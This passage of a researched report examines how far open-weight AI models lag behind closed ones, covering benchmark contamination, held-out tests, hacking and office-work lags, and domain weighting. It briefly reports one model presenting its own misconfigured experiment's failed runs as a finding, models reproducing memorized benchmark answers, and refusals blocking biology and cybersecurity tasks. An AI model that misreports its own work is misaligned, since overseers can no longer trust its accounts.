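Held-out questions may not stay equally secret from both sides. According to its July report, CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers but reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. DeepSeek therefore can't learn PortBench's questions from CAISI's tests, but CAISI has to send the questions outside its own computers to test a closed model. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on them, but doing so would lengthen the measured lag.

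### Z.ai's claim for GLM-5.2

CAISI and a Chinese developer disagreed again two months later. Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and described its coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Z.ai's claim is about coding, while CAISI's is about all the domains it tested, so the two don't directly contradict each other.

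CAISI's programming tests don't support Z.ai's claim either, however:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (held out) | 42% | 44% | 60% | 61% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75% | 74% | 79% | 87% |

GLM-5.2 scores below even the older Opus 4.6 on both tests. CAISI emphasizes the difference on PortBench, which is about 18 points and too large to be chance. But GLM-5.2 is also 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on the public test, so the dispute doesn't depend on whether the questions are secret. Z.ai probably relied on other coding benchmarks, ran the tests differently, or both.

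The Chinese lag may well have shrunk between April and June, as CAISI's estimates of eight months and then six suggest, but some of the difference could come from a change in the tests. For its July assessment, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro was 33 points behind GPT-5.5, and added a second hacking test. That left no abstract-reasoning domain, and CAISI published no ARC-AGI-2 score for GLM-5.2. On the eight benchmarks that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both took, V4 Pro averages 67.3% over the four remaining domains and GLM-5.2 averages 69.5%. Almost all of that small gain comes from hacking.

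CAISI had also changed its suite before. Its assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, published in December 2025, used neither PortBench nor any test of abstract reasoning. Only four benchmarks appear in all three assessments: SWE-Bench Verified, GPQA and two mathematics tests. Committing to a suite before each evaluation prevents CAISI from choosing tests based on their results, but it doesn't make one evaluation comparable with the next.

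### Private and public benchmarks

Results for one follower on nine benchmarks aren't enough to tell whether private tests generally give longer lags. Ihle (2026) looked at 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. In May 2026, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

The study sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. Many benchmarks lack scores for some important models, so the researchers dropped a threshold if an untested model would probably have passed it first. About 110 data points remain. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements about which to keep, and the researchers overruled it in some cases, always to keep points it would have dropped.

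On both groups of benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two groups share no tests, so their agreement makes the trend more credible. But the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shrank over much of the same period, a decline Dborin traced largely to coding.

Some of the study's likely errors make the lag on private tests look longer than it is. Faulty hosting can lower open-weight models' scores, and closed models have more chances to pass a threshold early by luck because benchmarks usually test more of them. Leaks could have the same effect. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, which counts as private, and testers have sent ARC-AGI puzzles to closed models through their developers' services. If closed models benefited from these leaks, they passed some thresholds too early.

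Other errors make the measured lags too short. Developers themselves reported many of the older public scores, including about 70% of those on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Developers also train on tasks that are easy to score automatically, and private benchmarks also consist largely of such tasks. The researchers therefore speculate that the lag is even longer on real work than on private tests.

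A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the private and public benchmarks test different things. The private ones include the ARC-AGI puzzles, trick questions, unusual machine-learning tasks and METR's timed tasks. The public ones are mostly exams in science, mathematics and general knowledge, plus some programming. Open-weight models could be further behind on the private benchmarks because the questions are secret or because unfamiliar tasks are harder for them, and the data can't separate these explanations. When the researchers sorted the benchmarks by subject, reasoning had the longest lag, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private.

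Gradient's *Open vs closed model gap revisited* reports that Epoch AI has seen the same difference, plausibly because developers of open-weight models work harder to raise their scores on published tests. As a counterexample, it cites the Vals Index, which it describes as built on private expert-written tasks with the same software for every model. The open-weight Kimi K3 came third on that index, behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. So an open-weight model can do very well on private tests if they cover work it is good at, such as finance, law or coding.

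### Leaked answers on SWE-Bench Verified

The most detailed recent evidence of contamination concerns closed models. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 with 500 repair tasks from public software projects. AI developers also train models on code from such projects, so a model may have seen the original repair. OpenAI checked for this by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to make them reveal what they had memorized (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

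All three models had memorized some tasks. GPT-5.2 described the exact code change after being given a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID number.

Remembering leaked answers can help a model because many of the tests are unfair. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59% of them. Some tests require a particular function name that the task never mentions, so a correct repair fails unless the model guesses or remembers the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which make up 6.2% of the benchmark. If it solved them all from memory, leaked answers raised its score by about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months, which was 6 points.

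OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. But its study doesn't show that contamination makes followers look closer to the leader, because it didn't probe any open-weight or Chinese model. Followers have surely trained on the same public code, but they may have memorized either more or less of it than the leader has. The flawed tests can also make models look close, even if none has memorized anything. Models that fail all 82 flawed tasks can't score above 84%, so their scores will be close together near that ceiling.

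OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder leaks there. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that two open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 (58.6%) and GLM-5.1 (58.4%), have the best scores on that benchmark, just ahead of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. All six models compared are within 4.4 points of each other, or about 32 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported that an automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. Some of these tasks reject correct work and others accept incomplete work. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The broken tasks may have affected the order of the six models as much as their ability did, so the ranking is poor evidence that open-weight models had caught up.

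### Are closed models more robust?

Even without any leaks, closed models may be more robust than open-weight models with similar scores, as Lambert argues in Interconnects. For example, he says users notice having to restart open-weight agents more often in long sessions. He also points to WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, two benchmarks with unusual tasks on which open-weight models are very far behind.

He doesn't attribute this to cheating. He thinks Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, because appearing close to the frontier helps them raise money and win users. But he calls it naive to explain their success only by overfitting to benchmarks, and notes that open-weight models do unexpectedly well on many obscure tests. Jack Clark, who writes Import AI, agrees that open-weight models sometimes generalize less well than their scores suggest. Clark cofounded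 Anthropic, whose business benefits if customers believe this.

CAISI's results allow a small check of whether closed models are more robust. If they are, a closed model that ties with V4 Pro on public tests should beat it on held-out ones. Opus 4.6 does, as it is level with V4 Pro on six public tests but leads by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.4 mini roughly ties with V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified (73% to 74%) but does not beat it on PortBench (41% to 44%). If tuning or contamination at DeepSeek caused V4 Pro's drop between those two tests, GPT-5.4 mini should have dropped less, unless the same had happened at OpenAI.

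Two pairs of models are too few for a firm conclusion, and PortBench scores have standard errors of several points. But the second pair suggests another explanation for V4 Pro's weakness on held-out tests. V4 Pro may be weaker than Opus 4.6 for reasons unrelated to its being an open model, and the easier public tests may not show the difference. The same explanation would account for GPT-5.4 mini doing equally badly on PortBench.

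### Tests that could settle the dispute

The cleanest way to measure the effect of leaks and tuning would be to split one benchmark at random, publish half and keep the other secret. Suppose that a year later a leader scores 85% on the public half and 83% on the secret half, while a follower scores 82% and 72%. The leader is then ahead by 3 points on the public half and 11 on the secret half. Since the two halves were equally hard at first, the 8-point difference must come from what the developers did with the public half, or from chance. Each half would need at least 500 questions, because even at that size the 95% margin of error on the 8 points is about 7.

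The choice of subjects needs a different remedy. A tester could publish its benchmarks and their weights before a model comes out, and keep them the same from one evaluation to the next. Developers could then object to the weights before they know who benefits. If the questions are secret, the tester could publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the questions, to prove later that nobody had altered them. It could also report the lag with each domain left out, so that readers who don't care about abstract puzzles, for example, could see the lag without them.

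Several bodies would have to run the tests, because no single one has everyone's trust. The British and American governments took a first step in July, when their institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot planned to release its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. Two allied governments are also unlikely to convince anyone who suspects an American bias. A measured lag would be much harder to dismiss if a Chinese institute ran the same secret tests on its own computers and found the same lag, but the British and American institutes would first have to trust it with the questions.

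## Leads that differ from one domain to another

DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two or about eight months behind, depending mainly on whether the tests included hacking, porting software and abstract puzzles. If models have one general ability, both figures estimate the same lead, and a better mix of tests would show which is closer. If models have many separate abilities, the lead has to be measured separately for each one, and both figures can be right.

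### When the weights decide

If developer A is ahead of developer B in every domain, A leads however anyone weights the domains. This depends only on the order within each domain, so the units don't matter either. But if B is ahead in even one domain, some set of weights puts B first. Here is an example with three domains:

| | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 170 | 160 | 10 |
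| Software | 160 | 166 | −6 |
| Hacking | 164 | 162 | 2 |
| Average, equal weights | 164.7 | 162.7 | 2 |
| Average, 60% software and 20% each for the others | 162.8 | 164.0 | −1.2 |

The order reverses when software gets more than half the weight and mathematics and hacking split the rest equally. The scores don't determine which weights to use, so a software company and a mathematics department could disagree about who leads without either being wrong.

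Something similar happened in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on Epoch's general index. Lee reports that Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics index but scored 164 to Fable's 167 on the software index. Epoch puts the domain scores on the same scale as the general index, so at the frontier's recent pace of about 1.2 points a month, Astra was a little under two months ahead overall and two and a half months behind in software.

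Requiring a leader to win every test would be too strict, because scores are noisy. A leader with a 90% chance of beating the follower on any one test would win all of nine such tests only 39% of the time. A single loss therefore means little unless it is larger than the margin of error or recurs on similar tests.

When progress is steady, the lag on an index is a weighted average of the lags in its domains. It therefore lies between the shortest and longest of those lags, whatever weights the index uses, so a tester can show the full range of possible index lags by publishing those two.

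### How far behind open-weight models are in hacking

Three groups measured this lag in 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes two kinds of test it ran on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and on DeepSeek V4 Pro. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering. Eighteen need only a technical background, eight need a specialist with ten or more years of experience, and the rest are in between. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

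At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other kind of test is a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI published detailed results for one such network, which has 32 steps and about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older.

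AISI considers the network results weaker evidence, because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. A model may stall because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. If GLM-5.2 stalled for the second reason, its extra three months of lag come from difficulty with long-running work, and might appear in any domain where tasks take many hours.

At the developers' advertised prices, a full network run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. About 70 V4 Pro runs would have cost as much as one Opus run, which would help an attacker who needs only one successful run.

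AISI says the lag in hacking had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so it appears to have shrunk. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare new results with old ones, which makes the drop more credible. But the 2026 figures come from only two followers, and AISI has not published the 2025 evaluations in detail.

The American institute, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking. This matches the result from AISI's narrow tasks, although CAISI used different tests. One consists of security puzzles, and the other, ExploitBench, measures how far models get in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

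CAISI fitted one item response model for hacking and another for all domains together. Hacking is one of the four domains in the overall estimate, so if GLM-5.2 was four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall, it was probably more than six months behind in at least one other domain. Software is the most likely one, because CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own programming test.

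Two months earlier, hacking had contributed more to V4 Pro's gap in CAISI's tests than any other domain. Chinese or open-weight models are therefore not always weak at hacking, and the domains where one follower lags are a poor guide to where the next one will.

A four-month lag can also coincide with a large gap in scores. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while two closed models released about two months earlier, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, scored 41% and 57%. AISI describes those two models' jump in hacking ability in April as one of the largest it has seen. It warns that the four-month lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

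By October, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with GPT-5.5 on Epoch's Cyber ECI, the hacking version of its index, with a score of 160 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-5.4 157 points, GPT-5.5 162 and Mythos Preview 165, but warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. Checking when a closed model first passed 160 points gives a similar lag, since Mythos Preview had done so on 7 April, 192 days before Epoch published GLM-5.3's result.

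Much of the apparent growth in the hacking lag, from four months in June to more than six in October, comes from counting to different dates. AISI and CAISI counted to the day GLM-5.2 came out, while Epoch counted to the middle of October. GLM-5.3 was available by 9 September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) included it in a comparison, so by the same look-up it was at most about five months behind at release. The remaining difference of a month or less could easily come from the tests.

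### Furniture, office work and the general lag

Epoch AI reports that the best score on its furniture assembly test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open-weight models lag by seven months on this test, but that figure is based on only 60 photographs of three builds.

Sixty questions would normally be too few to measure a lag, but a small test can give a fairly precise one while scores on it are rising fast. At a score of 80%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points (if each photograph is one question). The frontier was gaining 5 points a month, so this error equals about one month of progress. The true error is probably larger, because photographs of the same piece of furniture are not independent questions.

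GLM-5.3 did much better at automating office work than at hacking. In September it completed 62% of the business workflows in a test by Artificial Analysis, ahead of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol at 60%, though behind GPT-6 Astra at 69%. In hacking, it was still slightly below GPT-5.5, which is older than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The published lags for open-weight models in these domains can be set beside the general ones:

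| Follower | What the test covers | Tester | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | AISI | June 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | AISI | June 2026 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | CAISI | June 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | All domains | CAISI | June 2026 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
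| Best open-weight models | Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Best open-weight models | General index | Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |

Some of this variation comes from differences in the followers, the dates and the rules for deciding when a follower has caught up, rather than from the domains. CAISI's two figures give the best comparison between domains, because they come from the same tester and describe the same model on the same date. They differ by two months.

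### How much one general factor explains

If a single ability determined all scores, models would rank in the same order on every test, apart from noise. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the 2025 analysis by Greg Burnham that Ho and colleagues cite, examined how closely real scores fit this pattern. Burnham used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores using those of the five most similar models.

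Burnham then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. The method then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

The first component explained about half of the variation. All the main benchmarks had positive and fairly similar weights in it, from 0.30 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems. A model that did well on one test therefore tended to do well on the others, as one would expect if the tests measured a general ability. The other half of the variation is a mixture of noise and more specific skills. Filling in a model's missing scores from similar models may have made the general pattern look stronger than it is.

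The second component was much smaller. Tests of agents that operate a computer or play the factory-building game Factorio had high positive weights in it, while tests of vision and advanced mathematics had negative ones. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 at the bottom. Burnham named this component "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant compared with the components that appear in random data.

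The same contrast has since reappeared in models outside Burnham's data. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score on Epoch's scale was 6 points above its software score, and Fable 5.1 beat it only in software. A chance pattern would have been unlikely to recur between the same two companies a year later, so the second component is probably real, though small.

Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In what he calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs very different tasks, so a developer that improves it gets better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and the companies can afford to develop them.

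Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but leads behave differently. In a deep world, a follower that catches up in coding should soon catch up elsewhere. In a contingent world, a follower can buy training data for coding and catch up there, but remain a year behind in something that nobody paid to improve. Burnham thinks Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers the heavy spending on specialized training data stronger evidence.

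He suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for. Furniture assembly may come close, though nobody outside the companies knows what their training data contain. The lag there is seven months, only one month longer than the stricter estimate for the general index, so there is little sign of a separate lead. However, V4 Pro was 33 points behind GPT-5.5 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that there is one.

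### The case for a general index

One argument for using a single number is that it predicts most results well, whatever the reason. In another analysis, Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The general index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, though its correlation with one of them was 0.46.

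The 0.90 is high partly because Epoch calculates the index from those same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' check against time horizons, which were not used in the fit, is better evidence that a composite score predicts more than the benchmarks it is calculated from.

But both results come from models that vary widely in strength, which raises the correlations, as Epoch cautions. The results don't help anyone decide between two models released in the same month.

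A simple calculation shows how much the choice of models matters. Suppose a model's score in a domain is its general ability plus a deviation specific to that domain, and that these deviations are typically 3 points. That is roughly what the known scores suggest. Astra's mathematics score was 4 points above its general score and its software score was 2 below, while Fable 5.1's software score was 3 above. If general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, the correlation between two domains is:

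10² ÷ (10² + 3²) = 0.92

The five leading models on Epoch's index in late October all had between 166 and 169 points, a standard deviation of about 1.4. Among models that differ so little in general ability, the correlation would be:

1.4² ÷ (1.4² + 3²) = 0.18

The general index would then explain most of the differences among models released over several years, but hardly any of the differences among the leaders in particular domains. Three deviations are too few for a good estimate of their typical size, but even if it were only 2 points, the correlation among the leaders would still be below a third.

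### Two leaders on real work

The leaders' results in November 2026 fit this calculation. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's general index. But when Hong hand-graded their work on Epoch's own tasks, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the previous round worked. The percentage is the share of checklist items that the work satisfied, judged by the standards Epoch applies to its employees, and 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over. The round had 11 tasks, including graphics, short research reports, data tools and experiment design. Each model had one attempt, without help, and roughly the information a new employee would get. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%, although Astra was 3 points ahead on the general index.

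With so few tasks, even a 17-point lead could be partly luck. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 25 points across 11 tasks, the 95% interval for the average difference is about 17 points either way. If the November round had a similar number of tasks and as much variation, Fable's lead was barely larger than chance would explain.

The lead can't be converted into months either, because the items on the checklist are not equally hard. Satisfying the easy half would earn the same 50% score as satisfying the hard half. Hong and colleagues found models better at suggesting research directions than at designing experiments that would work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

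Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing it makes sense for tracking what remains to be automated, but it made Fable's lead look smaller if rival models failed the task more often.

Another test from the same month put the two companies in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report results on 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, law, biology and software engineering, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, though the researchers call Astra bad at software engineering.

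SemiAnalysis, which made GDPx, chose domains where it expects the most capable models to matter most, and deliberately left out government and real estate. A benchmark that weighted domains by their share of the economy would include both. Either approach is reasonable, but neither reflects the work of a particular customer. Epoch's tasks represent one employer's work quite well, but a law firm that ran the same kind of test on its own work might rank the models differently.

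Kan and colleagues also published a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, because safety filters sometimes stop the leading models from attempting tasks in those domains. This ranking also gives partial credit in law and finance. They think either ranking could be considered correct. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology, which they attribute mainly to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refusing more often. A customer who needs help with biology may well be better off with Neon, but that result doesn't show that Google's models are more capable.

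### When one figure is enough

A single figure for the lead is reliable when the gap in general ability is large compared with how far each model's scores in individual domains deviate from its overall score. If each model's deviations are typically 3 points, the difference between two models' deviations is typically 4.2 points (3 × √2). If these differences are normally distributed, a model that is 2 points behind overall will be ahead in about one domain in three. A model that is 8 points behind, the average gap that Epoch AI found between open-weight and closed models in early 2026, will be ahead in only about 3% of domains.

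A single number is enough to show that closed models lead open-weight ones, but it is less reliable for showing by how much, because 4.2 points equal three and a half months at the frontier's recent rate of progress. If the general lag is six months, lags of three months in one domain and nine in another would be unremarkable, even if the tests had no error. Testers found lags of four to seven months in hacking and furniture assembly, which are well within that range.

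The best models from OpenAI and Anthropic are often 2 or 3 points apart, so a profile by domain is less misleading than a single rank. The profile should give the score or lag in each domain with its margin of error, and the domain weight at which the order would reverse. In the example with three domains, "A leads unless software counts for more than half" is more useful than A's average lead of 2 points.

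The right figure also depends on the decision. Someone defending a network needs the lag in hacking, regardless of the lag in mathematics. A company choosing a model should weight the domains by their importance to its work, or test the models on that work as Epoch did. A government that wants to know how quickly frontier abilities spread in general has a better reason to use one number, since it cares about many domains and their deviations partly cancel out. It would still need the shortest lag separately if that lag is in a domain where abilities that spread early could do serious harm.
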